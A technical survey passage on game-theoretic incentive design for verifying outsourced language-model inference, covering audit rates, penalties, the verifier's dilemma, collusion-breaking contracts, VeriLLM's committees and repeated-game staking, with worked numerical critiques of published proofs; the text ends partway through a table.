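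Even perfect arbitration does not remove the incentive to use a smaller model when everyone else does. Suppose the right model costs 1 to run, the smaller one costs 0.2, and the fee is 1.2. If everyone uses the smaller model, each party makes a profit of 1.0. An auditor who runs the right model instead will cause a dispute and win it, but still receives only the usual fee, so its profit falls to 0.2. A provider who switches to the right model also makes 0.2.

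Belenkiy and colleagues found the same problem with two contractors in 2008. They proposed paying a bounty to an honest contractor who exposes a cheat. In the example, the bounty has to be more than 0.8 to make up for the extra computing cost, and in general they set it at no less than the fee. The large reward that Kong and colleagues give the winner of a dispute has the same effect.

The general form of Proof of Sampling includes a bounty of this kind when there are at least two auditors, because the only honest auditor receives all of R_V. With two auditors and R_V = 2.4, that auditor makes 1.4, compared with 1.0 for going along with the fraud. spML has only one auditor, so there is no other auditor's share to gain.

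The May 2024 version of the paper describes honesty as the "unique Nash Equilibrium in pure strategies". This follows from the paper's assumptions only because the first one rules out matching wrong answers. Hyperbolic's announcement, published a few days earlier, said that "a pure strategy Nash equilibrium is attainable". A later version of the paper, with four more authors, also claims a pure equilibrium without calling it unique. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether providers would choose the honest equilibrium or the more profitable one.

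The theorem also assumes that arbitration is always correct. In spML, the other nodes arbitrate, so a third of them can block a verdict and two-thirds can convict an honest provider. The formula for p does not account for this. If 90% of the nodes collude, it gives an audit rate of only 9.9%, although the colluders could win any vote.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. Each voter has to run the model to find out who cheated, so a dispute in a network of 1,000 nodes could take 1,000 computations. If the penalty is worth 100 computations, a saboteur could make the network do ten times as much work as the penalty covers. Zhang and Wang reply that disputes never happen if every node is rational, but that holds only if honest results match bit for bit.

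### Paying for the risk of false accusation

Yao and colleagues allow for checks that make mistakes. In TAO, a result can face either a random audit or a voluntary challenge, and the two rates add up. If together they cover a share a of requests and a check misses a share ε1 of cheats, the overall chance of catching a cheat is

d = a(1 − ε1).

An honest provider makes R − C − ε2F on average, because it sometimes loses the penalty by mistake. A lazy cheat who runs a cheaper model makes R − C′ − dF. With Δ = C − C′, honesty pays better if

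F > Δ / (d − ε2).

For this formula to be right, ε2 has to be the chance that an honest request leads to a penalty, including the chance that nobody checks it. If ε2 is instead the false-accusation rate of a single check, the honest provider's risk per request is aε2, and the condition becomes

F > Δ / (a(1 − ε1 − ε2)).

The difference matters when audits are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of requests, misses 0.1% of cheats and wrongly condemns 5% of the honest results it checks. Only 0.25% of honest requests then lead to a false accusation, and a penalty of about 21Δ is enough to deter cheating. Using the 5% false-accusation rate for ε2 in the first formula would put the denominator just below zero, wrongly implying that no penalty could deter cheating.

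The client can set the rate of random audits but not the rate of voluntary challenges. If the protocol relies on challengers for half of a and they stop challenging, d also falls by half.

Honest providers will take part only if the fee covers their expected losses from false accusations, so R must be at least C + aε2F. To see how much this adds, suppose that:

- a request costs the provider 1 cent, and a smaller model would save 0.7 cents;
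- an auditor checks 5% of requests;
- the check misses 0.15% of cheats and rejects 1.9% of honest runs, the error rates reported for VeriLLM.

To deter a lazy cheat, the penalty has to be at least 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.9795), or 14.3 cents. An honest provider then loses an average of 0.014 cents per request to false accusations, so a fee of 1.014 cents covers its costs, 1.4% more than it would need without them.

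If a wrong answer is also worth a dollar to a cheating provider, who keeps the dollar even if caught, the penalty has to rise to $20.56. An honest provider's expected loss then rises to 1.95 cents per request, and the fee has to be at least 2.95 cents, almost three times the cost of the computation. The honest provider faces a false penalty of $20.56 about once every 1,050 requests, which a small business may be unable to afford even if the fees cover it on average.

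More frequent audits would not make this cheaper. They permit a smaller penalty, but honest providers then face false accusations more often. If the penalty is as low as deterrence allows, the expected loss per request is

(Δ + G) · ε2 / (1 − ε1 − ε2),

and the audit rate cancels out. With these error rates, the client pays honest providers an extra 1.9% of whatever gain it wants to deter. Reducing false accusations from 1.9% to 0.1% would lower this to 0.1%, which supports the emphasis in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* on lowering the false-flag rate of audits as the main engineering target. The formula also shows when penalties stop working altogether. A check that condemns honest results as often as it catches cheats can't deter anyone, whatever the penalty.

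### The game of coding

A client may be unable to rerun a computation and have no deposit to confiscate. The game of coding, a theory developed for decentralised machine learning, covers this case by relying on a cheat's incentive to have its answers accepted. In the basic model, described in *Game of Coding*, several nodes each report a number that should equal some true value u. An honest node's report is off by at most a small rounding error, while dishonest nodes can report any number. The client accepts the reports if the highest and lowest are close enough together, and uses their midpoint.

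Nodes earn rewards only for accepted reports, and a rejected report can't influence the result. A rational adversary therefore wants both a large error and a high probability of acceptance, and has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Dishonest nodes that only wanted to do damage could instead report extreme numbers and make the client reject everything. The client also wants a high probability of acceptance, but with a small error.

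The client and the adversary play a Stackelberg game, in which the client first announces the largest gap it will accept and the adversary then responds. For each possible gap, the client calculates the largest error the adversary can cause at each probability of acceptance, and finds which combination of error and probability the adversary would prefer. The client then chooses the gap that gives it the best outcome.

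One example has a single honest node, whose error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so two honest reports can differ by at most 2. The adversary maximises log(MSE) + ¾ log(PA), where MSE is the mean squared error of accepted results and PA is the probability of acceptance. The client maximises 25PA − MSE.

| Largest accepted gap | Adversary's report is off by | Probability of acceptance | Mean squared error | Client's score |
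| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 2.3 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 | about 6.1 | 0.807 | 10.07 | 10.1 |

The adversary picks the direction of its error at random, and the client rejects the two reports if the honest node's error leaves them too far apart. Two honest reports never differ by more than 2, but with 2 as the limit, the client gets a usable result only 37% of the time. The client does best with a limit of 6.75, although the typical error is then about 3.2 (the square root of 10.07), more than three times the largest error an honest node can make.

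Which limit is better for the client depends on the weights in its score. If acceptance were worth 10 instead of 25, the strict limit would score 1.6 and the loose one −2.0. The adversary's preferences matter too. In a second example, the adversary gives acceptance a weight of ¼, and the client, which now maximises PA/√MSE, gets a result 21% of the time. Losing the reward has little effect on an adversary that cares mainly about the error, much as it has little effect on one with a large outside gain.

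The approach's main attraction is that it doesn't need an honest majority. The outcome depends on how many nodes are honest, regardless of how many are dishonest, so an adversary gains nothing by creating extra identities. However, at least one node must be honest, and the approach measures error as the error in a number, which has no obvious equivalent for a language model's reply. It also tolerates errors far larger than rounding, whereas an audit with a penalty is meant to eliminate cheating.

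The original model requires the client to know what the adversary wants. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) drops this assumption, and *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) studies the losses that build up while the client learns how the adversary weighs error against acceptance. For training, *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes an extension called VISTA, which adjusts the acceptance limit together with the learning rate over many rounds. A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of any one accepted error on the weights but also slows training.

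## Paying and policing the checkers

A client that re-runs results itself can choose an audit rate and keep to it. Many protocols instead rely on other people, who want to be paid for checking, and this can lead to the verifier's dilemma. If the checkers' only reward is a share of a caught cheat's stake, they earn nothing while everyone is honest, so they stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

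Teutsch and Reitwießner describe the verifier's dilemma among blockchain miners, who earn money for adding blocks of transactions but nothing for checking other miners' blocks. A miner who stops to check falls behind in the race to add the next block. They blame the dilemma for temporarily disrupting the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

### The dilemma as a game

Suppose one provider faces one challenger. Cheating saves the provider Δ but costs it a penalty F if the challenger checks. Checking costs the challenger k and always exposes cheating, and the challenger earns a bounty B for catching it.

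As in the inspection game that Zhang and Wang used to criticise opML, both act at random in equilibrium. The provider cheats with a probability q at which checking breaks even on average, and the challenger checks with a probability p at which cheating does:

qB = k, so q = k/B

pF = Δ, so p = Δ/F

With k = 1 and B = 100, the provider cheats on 1% of results. If Δ is 0.8 and F is 200, the challenger checks only 0.4% of them, so almost all the cheating succeeds.

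Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs, so a larger penalty ends up reducing checking rather than cheating. Suppose the protocol raises the penalty F to 2,000 and leaves the bounty at 100. Cheating now loses money at the old checking rate, so the provider cheats less. The challenger then finds fewer cheats and checks less, until cheating breaks even again. The cheating rate returns to 1%, where the expected bounty just covers the cost of a check.

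| Penalty F | Bounty B | Results the challenger checks | Results on which the provider cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Only a larger bounty reduces cheating. The bounty usually comes out of the penalty, so the two can grow together, but the bounty has to stay well below the penalty. Otherwise a provider could report its own cheating from a second account and get its money back.

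### Two models of rollups

Landis (2023) applied this reasoning to systems like Arbitrum in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*. Landis calls a mechanism secure only if it has a single pure equilibrium and that equilibrium is the intended behaviour. Rollups would meet this standard if checkers could spot errors for free. But if checking costs anything, a checker is better off not checking when the provider is honest.

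Landis also lets the checker challenge without looking, at the risk of its own stake. In the numerical example, both sides stake s, looking costs s/24, a successful fraud is worth 24s, and a successful challenge pays s/2. In Landis's solution, the provider is honest 67/96 of the time, or about 70%. That solution sets the checker's average payoff to zero instead of making its options equally good, so it is not an equilibrium. Against that provider, the checker would do better to look every time.

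An equilibrium does exist with the same numbers, in which the provider cheats with probability (s/24)/(s/2), or 1 in 12. The checker checks the result 24 times out of 25, because a provider caught cheating loses the 24s as well as its stake. One result in 300 is then both false and unchecked. Landis's main conclusion still holds, since there is no equilibrium in which the provider is always honest.

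In parallel work, Mamageishvili and Felten also found no pure equilibrium, but they calculated how often the system would fail (*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, 2023). Both work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. In their model, a checker who catches a false claim receives the provider's deposit R, and the checker loses a deposit L if a false claim gets through. The cheating rate is k/(R + L).

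In their example, a check costs $1, the provider's deposit is $1 million, the checker's is $100,000, and a successful fraud would steal $1 billion. The provider cheats on about one claim in 1.1 million, and the checker examines 99.9% of claims. About one claim in 1.1 billion is false and gets through, for an average loss of 91 cents per claim. The dilemma still exists, but it does little harm because the bounty is a million times the cost of a check. If a check cost one cent, keeping the same cheating rate would require deposits totaling $11,000, which is a lot of money to guarantee a chatbot's answer.

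Adding checkers doesn't make this system safer. The chance that at least one of them checks has to leave the provider indifferent between cheating and being honest, so it stays at 99.9% however many there are. With 12 checkers, each checks only 44% of the time. They also share the bounty, which reduces each one's reward for checking, so the provider cheats nearly six times as often as with one checker. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case others go offline.

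### Planted errors

One remedy is to make sure that checkers have something to find. If a share f of all results contains deliberate errors and finding one pays J, checking is worthwhile whenever fJ > k, even if every provider is honest. Truebit plants an error in about one task in a thousand, so the reward, which it calls a jackpot, has to be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. It works as follows:

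1. The provider commits to a secret random number before taking the task. After doing the work, it commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer.
2. The secret number and the hash of the next Ethereum block together determine whether to plant an error. Only the provider can work this out. It then puts forward one of the two answers.
3. Checkers recompute the task and decide whether to challenge.
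4. After the deadline, the provider reveals the secret number. If the error was deliberate, the challengers share the jackpot and the client gets the correct answer. If it was not, a dispute game settles the matter.

Every provider plants errors. Landis points out that if only certain machines did, such as those of the foundation behind a blockchain, checkers might watch only those machines.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that this remedy would require clients to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% on each task, so a $1 computation would cost between $6 and $51. The jackpot, J, also gives one person a reason to challenge under many names to collect a larger share. To discourage this, Truebit pays each of c challengers only J/2^(c−1), so ten challengers together receive about 2% of the jackpot.

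A saboteur can exploit this rule by filing a hundred challenges against a planted error, which leaves the honest checkers almost none of the jackpot. If they give up, the saboteur can post a false result unopposed. Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that checkers should keep choosing tasks at random. If each task has five checkers on average, the chance that nobody examines a given result is about 0.7%. But this assumes enough checkers stay after losing a jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner also concede that no penalty can deter every attacker, because Truebit has no way to measure what a false result is worth outside the system.

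For language models, the planted errors would also have to resemble real fraud. If checkers can earn jackpots by spotting gibberish, they have no reason to run the more demanding test that detects a quantized model.

### Testing whether checkers are awake

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest testing the checkers instead. The provider publishes the input but at first hides the result. Each checker hashes the result together with a secret it shares with the provider, and must send a short message only if the hash falls below a threshold. A checker who has not computed the result cannot tell whether to send the message.

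If a checker must respond to a claim with probability P and loses its deposit L if it fails to, skipping the check costs it PL on average. Ignoring the small costs and payments for messages, checking is worthwhile when PL > k, where k is the cost of a check. With a $1 check and a $100,000 deposit, it is enough to require a response on just over one claim in 100,000. Checking every claim is then a pure equilibrium, which bounties alone could not achieve.

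The Randomized Attention Test, described in *Looking for Attention*, is simpler. When a provider posts the Merkle root of a new state, the contract occasionally picks one of N checkers at random. That checker must send the two hashes directly below the root before a deadline or pay a penalty. If they don't produce the posted root, a dispute begins. The contract has to test a share π of claims such that

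π × penalty / N ≥ k.

The worked example assumes that a checker's computer costs $600 a month and a claim arrives every ten minutes, so k is about 14 cents. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, the contract has to test 0.28% of claims. That means one test every two or three days, and each checker can expect one about every 75 days.

A checker who passes may still be unable to win a dispute. *Looking for Attention* cites a 2024 incident at the rollup Kroma involving misconfigured dispute software. The two hashes are also the same for every checker, so ten checkers could share the work of one. Mamageishvili and Felten's version has a similar weakness, since one checker can give the others the result.

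Both tests also need bitwise reproducible runs, or attentive checkers could lose money over rounding differences.

### Proof of diligence

In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), Rana, Bala, Tyagi and two colleagues at Witness Chain make each checker's proof different. Their company built a network of such checkers, called watchtowers. A watchtower re-runs a batch of transactions and builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate states. Nobody publishes the tree's root, so a watchtower must either do the work or get the root from someone who has.

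The watchtower then feeds the root into a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a secret key. Only the key's owner can compute the output, but they can prove it is correct. If the output falls below a threshold, the watchtower wins a bounty and publishes the proof. Other watchtowers check the proof against their own root, and anyone who submitted a false one loses their stake.

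With ten equal watchtowers and the suggested settings, each wins the bounty about one time in five, so the bounty must exceed five times the cost of the work. Rana and colleagues prove that diligence is a dominant strategy if the watchtowers do not cooperate.

The trial version on an Ethereum test network produced weaker proofs than the design calls for. To save computation, it recorded the intermediate states of only one block in each batch, so a proof showed only that the watchtower had processed that block.

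### Assigned checkers and rewards for agreement

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) drops the jackpots. It assigns several providers to each task and requires each of them to submit an answer, so a provider cannot stay silent, just as an auditor cannot in Proof of Sampling. If the answers differ, a dispute game follows.

Another approach, peer prediction, pays checkers according to how their reports compare with those of other checkers. *It Takes Two* applies this approach to the verifier's dilemma. Peer prediction needs no referee who knows the truth, but checkers who always report "pass" without looking will always agree. Checkers therefore have to report something they can only know by doing the computation.

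Even then, they can share it, and comparison still cannot expose a provider and checkers who all agree to run the same smaller model.

### Contracts that reward betrayal

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tries to break up agreements to collude. The client gives the same task to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The paper analyses three contracts, including one that the companies make with each other in order to cheat.

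The first, the Prisoner's contract, rewards a company for betraying an agreement to cheat, much as Kong and colleagues' payments do, but the reward comes from the cheating company's deposit. If the work costs 1 and each deposit is 10, a company that secretly does the work despite the agreement gains 9.

The companies can respond with a Colluder's contract, in which each posts a further deposit, say 20, and loses it if it breaks their agreement. Betrayal now costs more than it earns, so collusion is stable again.

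The client counters collusion with the Traitor's contract, which lets one company report the collusion and still hand in the agreed false answer. The reporting company has kept to the Colluder's contract, so it doesn't lose its deposit under that contract, and the client spares it the penalty and pays it a reward. Each company knows the other could do this, so neither proposes collusion.

Dong and colleagues prove that both workers being honest is the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium that excludes empty threats. Running each contract on Ethereum cost less than a dollar. However, the client always pays for the work twice, and a trusted third party must decide who is right when the answers differ.

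Rana and colleagues object that the scheme covers only two companies and that the contract's output could expose the traitor. The Colluder's contract could then punish the traitor after all.

The watchtowers in Rana and colleagues' design face the same problem. If they all agree on a made-up root and put down deposits to enforce the agreement, each earns more than it would by checking diligently. Rana and colleagues therefore add a reward for an anonymous whistleblower. The reward has to cover the cost of a dispute and the stake that the whistleblower may lose for taking part. With ten watchtowers, this comes to about 120,000 times the cost of checking a batch, or roughly $720 at their estimate of 0.6 cents per batch. The whistleblower's identity must stay secret, and Rana and colleagues were still designing a way to ensure this.

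None of these schemes works if all the colluders have the same owner.

### VeriLLM

VeriLLM, which Wang and colleagues designed for language models, combines several of these remedies. It divides a model between groups of workers, so that everyone in a group holds the same layers. A request goes through the following steps:

1. A verifiable random function picks one provider and several checkers in each group.
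2. The providers write the reply and commit to the hidden states, the intermediate values that one group passes to the next.
3. The checkers receive the inputs to their layers for the whole text, recompute the outputs in one pass, and commit to their results for the last token.
4. Only then do they see the provider's outputs. Each checker compares them with its own and commits to a verdict.
5. A random draw selects positions in the hidden states. The checkers reveal their verdicts and their own values at those positions, and a contract compares the values with the provider's.
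6. The majority verdict decides. Checkers whose values fit receive a reward, and the others lose part of their stake.
7. A provider whose result the committee has rejected can appeal once to a larger, newly drawn committee.

A checker that skips the computation cannot copy the provider's values in step 4, because it had to commit to its own in step 3. It can still copy them if the provider sends them privately before step 3. Requests for checking look the same as requests to process a new prompt, so a worker who skips checks risks skipping paying work.

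The comparison allows for rounding differences by checking each number's exponent and digits separately. Fewer than 5% of the exponents may differ, at least 80% of the values with matching exponents must have nearly the same digits, and the mean difference must stay within 0.01. A further condition applies to the values whose exponents differ. Lowering the limit on exponents from 5% to 2% would reduce missed attacks from 0.15% to 0.03% but raise false rejections from 1.9% to 5.2%.

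Wang and colleagues tested the comparison on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Of 3,584 values, 1,240 were identical when an Nvidia RTX 5090 and an Apple M4 both ran the model as specified, but only 29 were identical when the provider used a quantized version. In trials on ten machines, VeriLLM caught at least 99.8% of simulated attacks of four kinds, including idle checkers, within three seconds on average.

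Blockchain fees came to about a third of a cent per task, which is high compared with the price of the computation. At 10 cents per million tokens, the 640 tokens in the speed test would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

### What VeriLLM's proof covers

The paper's introduction states that the possibility of an appeal makes honest voting the only Nash equilibrium. The appendix proves less than this, giving only two lemmas about committees and an example of suitable payments. Let r be the probability that a checker is honest, and μ the small chance that an honest run falls outside the tolerance.

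The first lemma applies if r > 1/(2(1 − μ)²), which means slightly more than half. The first committee then accepts an honest result more than half the time and a false one less than half the time. By the second lemma, an appeal committee decides correctly with probability at least 1 − ξ if its size is more than

ln(1/ξ) / (2(r(1 − μ) − ½)²).

If 70% of checkers are honest and μ is negligible, 58 members are enough for 99% certainty. If only 55% are honest, it takes more than 900.

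In the example payments, a provider gains 6 if the committee accepts its result and loses 2 if the committee rejects it. If it appeals and fails, it loses 10 in total. Appealing is therefore worthwhile if 6w − 10(1 − w) > −2, where w is the chance of winning. This simplifies to w > ½, so honest providers will appeal and cheats will not.

This analysis assumes that honest checkers always do the work, so it doesn't show that they have a reason to. In the example, a checker earns 6 for agreeing with the majority and loses 2 otherwise. Fraud by everyone is also an equilibrium, as in spML, because a lone checker who runs the right model loses 2. The lemmas avoid this case by assuming that most checkers are honest.

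The payments also protect honest providers better than they protect clients. If a corrupt committee accepts a false result, the provider has no reason to appeal. In the appendix, any checker can demand a second round, but the example includes no reward for doing so.

A third gap comes from the tolerance for rounding error. The algorithm in the appendix puts two checkers in the same group if their results are within 2ρ of each other, where ρ is the largest normal rounding error. It accepts the provider's result if it is within 2ρ of any result in the majority group. Suppose ρ is 1, the true value is 0, and three honest checkers report 0, 0.5 and 0.9, while two colluders report 2.8 and 4.7. Each of the five results is within 2 of the next, so they all form one group, and a provider who claims 6.6 passes. The proof excludes this case by assuming that dishonest checkers can only guess at random,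 but a colluder could easily compute the right value and then shift it.

### One honest party or an honest majority

Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider because a referee recomputes the disputed step. When checkers vote instead, four dishonest voters can outvote one honest one. VeriLLM's committees, the last stage of TAO and the arbitration in spML all use voting.

Random selection does not guarantee an honest committee even if most checkers in the network are honest. If f of n checkers collude and the protocol draws k of them, the chance that colluders form a majority is

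Σ C(f, t) · C(n − f, k − t) / C(n, k),

where the sum covers every t greater than k/2. With 100 checkers, 30 colluders and a committee of five, there are 75,287,520 possible committees. Colluders hold three seats in 9,804,900 of them, four in 1,918,350 and all five in 142,506. Together that is 15.8%, or nearly one committee in six.

The table compares this risk with the chance that a committee has no honest member at all, for a very large pool of checkers.

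| Colluders in the pool | Committee size | Colluders have a majority | No honest member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 5 | 16% | 1 in 412 |
| 30% | 15 | 5% | 1 in 70 million |
| 40% | 5 | 32% | 1 in 98 |
| 40% | 15 | 21% | 1 in 930,000 |

A protocol that needs only one honest member is therefore much safer with the same committee. With 30% colluders, an appeal committee of 59 lowers the risk of a corrupt majority to about 0.06%, but it requires 59 checks. If colluders learn who is on the committee before the provider commits to a result, they can choose to cheat only on requests where they hold a majority, which would be 16% of requests with five seats.

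Wang and colleagues assume an honest majority in the network as a whole, but they also claim that one honest checker per task is enough, because it can submit a cryptographic proof that the result is wrong. Yet they dismiss cryptographic proofs as impractical for models of this size. Without such a proof, an honest checker on a corrupt committee can only vote against the result, and under the example payments it loses part of its stake for doing so.

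## Providers audited repeatedly under the same stake

The one-round condition for deterring a lazy cheat, pαS ≥ Δ, assumes that the provider's whole stake is still in place. But one stake usually covers many requests, and some protocols take only a fraction α of the remaining stake each time they catch a cheat. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) point out in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that each penalty is then smaller than the one before, while every cheat still saves the provider Δ. They study restaking, in which deposits that already help secure Ethereum also serve as stakes for other services, but the argument applies to any protocol that takes a fraction of the remaining stake.

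Suppose a provider starts with a stake of 500 and saves 1 each time it cheats. An auditor checks 1% of requests, and each penalty takes 20% of the remaining stake. The one-round condition then holds with equality, since the expected penalty for the first cheat is 0.01 × 0.2 × 500 = 1.

| Times caught | Stake left | Next penalty | Average gain per cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
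| 1 | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 320 | 64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 256 | 51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 54 | 11 | 0.89 |

At first, cheating only breaks even. After the first penalty, it pays.

### How much more stake the provider needs

Let δ be the chance that the provider is still working under the same stake in the next round. If it always cheats, its average stake after t rounds is S(1 − pα)^t, so its average gain over honest work in that round is

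Δ − pαS(1 − pα)^t.

The provider reaches that round with probability δ^t. Weighting each round's gain by this probability and adding them up gives

Δ/(1 − δ) − pαS/(1 − δ(1 − pα)).

Cheating doesn't pay if this total is zero or less, which means

pαS ≥ Δ(1 + δpα/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1.038, so the provider in the example needs a stake of 519 instead of 500. The factor rises to 1.2 at δ = 0.99 and 3.0 at δ = 0.999, and grows without limit as δ nears 1.

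Dividing both sides by pα shows why:

S ≥ Δ/(pα) + Δ · δ/(1 − δ).

Here δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of rounds still to come, which is 19 at δ = 0.95. The stake must cover the one-round amount plus everything the provider could save by cheating in the future, because the protocol can never take more than S in total.

False accusations can reduce an honest provider's stake below this limit. If a faulty check takes 20% of a stake of 519, the provider has 415 left and would now profit from cheating.

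The size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues use one day for δ, but their audit rate and saving are per request. They say a provider may answer 10,000 to a million requests before leaving. If each request is a round, the factor is about 21 for 10,000 requests, and the provider in the example would need a stake of about 10,500. For a million requests, the factor is about 2,000 and the stake would be about a million.

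### The estimates for three services

Shang and colleagues estimate, for three services, how much a provider could gain by cheating, as a share of what it would earn honestly. At δ = 0.95, EigenAI has the highest estimate, between 5.4% and 8.2%, while VeriLLM's is between 2.6% and 3.9%. The lowest, between 1.5% and 2.5%, is for Sertn, an Inference Labs service that randomly asks providers for cryptographic proofs. These figures assume that each provider's stake only just meets the one-round condition.

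The audit rates and penalties that Shang and colleagues use are doubtful. They say they took them from the services' own documents, but *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) leaves both to later governance decisions. In VeriLLM, a committee checks every request, and the example penalties that Wang and colleagues give are fixed amounts. EigenCloud's *AI Beyond the Black Box* gives no rates for Sertn and says that providers with a bad record face more checks, whereas Shang and colleagues assume that the audit rate does not depend on a provider's record.

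The other inputs are estimates too. Shang and colleagues put the saving at 15–40% of the fee, based on price differences between models. They use withdrawals from the restaking platform EigenLayer to estimate that 0.5–1.5% of providers leave each day, and add a small cost for locked capital. From this they get a δ between 0.92 and 0.98, but the same figures give about 0.985 to 0.995.

The reported gains are also larger than those the formula gives. For Sertn, the inputs are an audit rate of 0.5%, a penalty of 10% of the stake and a saving of 15–25% of the fee. With these inputs, the formula gives a gain of 0.14–0.24%, about a tenth of the published figure.

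Real stakes may already be large enough to deter cheating. Shang and colleagues put them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee for one request. They calculate that 130 to 175 times the fee is enough if rounds last one day, settings are similar to EigenAI's, and cheating saves a quarter of the fee. If each request is a round, however, the required stake is about 2,600 times the fee for a provider that answers 10,000 requests, and about 25,000 times for one that answers 100,000. Whether cheating is profitable therefore depends mostly on how many requests one stake covers, and their calibration does not establish that number.

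### Top-ups, ejection and taking the whole stake

Compulsory top-ups solve this problem. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) describes a model in which a provider that fails a check can't work again until it has restored its full stake. Each cheat then risks the same penalty, so the one-round condition is enough again. In the example, five detected cheats cost the provider 500 with top-ups and 336 without. Qazi, of the investment firm Volt Capital, assumes that providers top up immediately. But if a provider can answer thousands of requests before an audit result arrives, all of those requests share one stake.

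Ejecting a provider at its first offence also works, even if the protocol takes only part of the stake. The provider can cheat until an audit catches it, but the one-round condition ensures that it gains nothing on average up to that point. It then loses its future profit V as well, so the condition for deterrence becomes

p(αS + V) ≥ Δ.

If the provider in the example makes a profit of 4 per round and δ is 0.95, V is 76. Getting caught then costs 176 instead of 100.

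Shang and colleagues nevertheless argue that ejection makes almost no difference. They assume that the protocol ejects a provider only when its stake has fallen to between 1% and 10% of the original amount, which takes 9 to 44 detected cheats. With one-day rounds and audit rates of 0.5–1%, that would take years, but a provider with δ = 0.95 stays only 20 days on average. Their conclusion does not apply to ejection at the first offence, and even late ejection could matter for a busy provider. At a 1% audit rate, catching 11 cheats takes about 1,100 requests, and a large service could answer that many in a day.

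Taking the whole stake deters cheating for a similar reason, because a provider with no stake left has to leave. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, this rule left cheating providers 84–87% worse off than honest ones, whichever strategy they used. Shang and colleagues object to the rule because a single false accusation would take an honest provider's whole stake. If an auditor checks 1% of requests and wrongly rejects 1.9% of honest results, as in VeriLLM's tests, an honest provider faces a false accusation about once every 5,300 requests. Exact comparison makes such errors rarer but does not rule them out. During testing, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory made honest runs differ, so they now require error-correcting memory.

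Partial slashing offers less protection than it seems to, because ten false accusations that each take 20% of the remaining stake still take 89% of the original. Qazi points out that deterrence depends on the amount the protocol takes, while the cost of locking up money depends on the whole stake. Taking all of a small stake is therefore cheaper than taking part of a large one. If an honest provider can top up its stake and continue, losing all of a stake of 100 hurts it no more than losing 20% of a stake of 500, and the smaller stake ties up only a fifth as much money. Of the simple fixes, a prompt top-up seems best, since it keeps penalties constant without driving out an honest provider after one mistake.

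### A penalty system with a memory

Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy, which has three parts.

1. **More audits after suspicious signals.** Each round produces a signal z between 0 and 1, based on unusual text, changes in response time or length, and disagreement with other providers on duplicate requests. A suspicion score s moves 2% of the way toward the latest signal each round. The audit rate is p_0 + βs, up to a maximum of 100%, with suggested values of p_0 = 1% and β = 0.5. A lasting signal of 0.1 would eventually raise the audit rate from 1% to 6%.
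2. **Larger penalties for a bad record.** The protocol keeps an estimate ρ of the probability that the provider is a cheat. A new provider starts at 5%, and each clean audit lowers this by about a tenth. The penalty is a fraction 0.2 + 0.3ρ of the stake, so it ranges from 20% to 50%.
3. **Delayed withdrawal.** When a provider asks to leave, the protocol releases its stake gradually over 200 rounds. A provider therefore can't cheat heavily and withdraw everything before an audit catches up.

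VeriLLM also delays withdrawals but holds the entire stake until a fixed waiting period ends. This protects better against cheating discovered late, because gradual release has already returned half the stake after 100 rounds.

The record can be unfair to honest providers. One failed check sets ρ to 100% and the updating rule can never lower it, so a single false accusation would leave an honest provider permanently facing the maximum penalty.

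Shang and colleagues' main theorem is that the system deters anyone who cheats at a constant rate if δ is above a certain threshold. They also conclude that the required stake stays finite as δ nears 1. But their proof treats the stake as constant, even though the remedy is meant to solve the problem of shrinking stakes. A protocol that takes larger fractions still can't take more than the whole stake, so a provider who could stay forever would profit from cheating unless the protocol ejected it or made it top up its stake. The error is visible in their result for a setting with frequent audits, where they calculate that a stake of 0.23 times the fee is sufficient, although a single cheat saves 0.25 times the fee.

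### Tests of the signal and the remedy

The remedy works only if cheating providers produce a stronger signal than honest ones. Shang and colleagues measured this on Qwen2.5 models with 200 prompts. The advertised models had 1.5, 7 or 14 billion 8-bit weights. In nine pairings, the researchers replaced the advertised model with a 4-bit version or a smaller model on a share q of requests.

The average signal was close to a · q^b, with a between 0.54 and 1.02 and b between 0.70 and 0.89. Because b is below 1, even a little cheating produces a fairly strong signal. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, the signal was 0.57 · q^0.83 with the 4-bit version and 0.83 · q^0.71 with a model of half a billion weights. A provider who cheats on 10% of requests would eventually face audit rates of about 5% and 9% in these two cases, compared with 1% for an honest provider.

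None of these substitutes was designed to avoid detection. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy would lose its advantage if a cheap model could imitate all the signals. The formula also assumes that an honest provider's signal is zero, but commercial services often differ for innocent reasons, such as a different chat template. Shang and colleagues also built their prompts from templates, so the signal may behave differently on ordinary traffic.

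The main simulations compare the remedy with two simple protocols that take 50% or 40% of the remaining stake. All three start with an audit rate of 20%, and δ is 0.95. The table shows how much more a cheating provider earns than an honest one.

| Cheating strategy | Simple protocol, 50% penalty | Simple protocol, 40% penalty | Remedy, 10–50% penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
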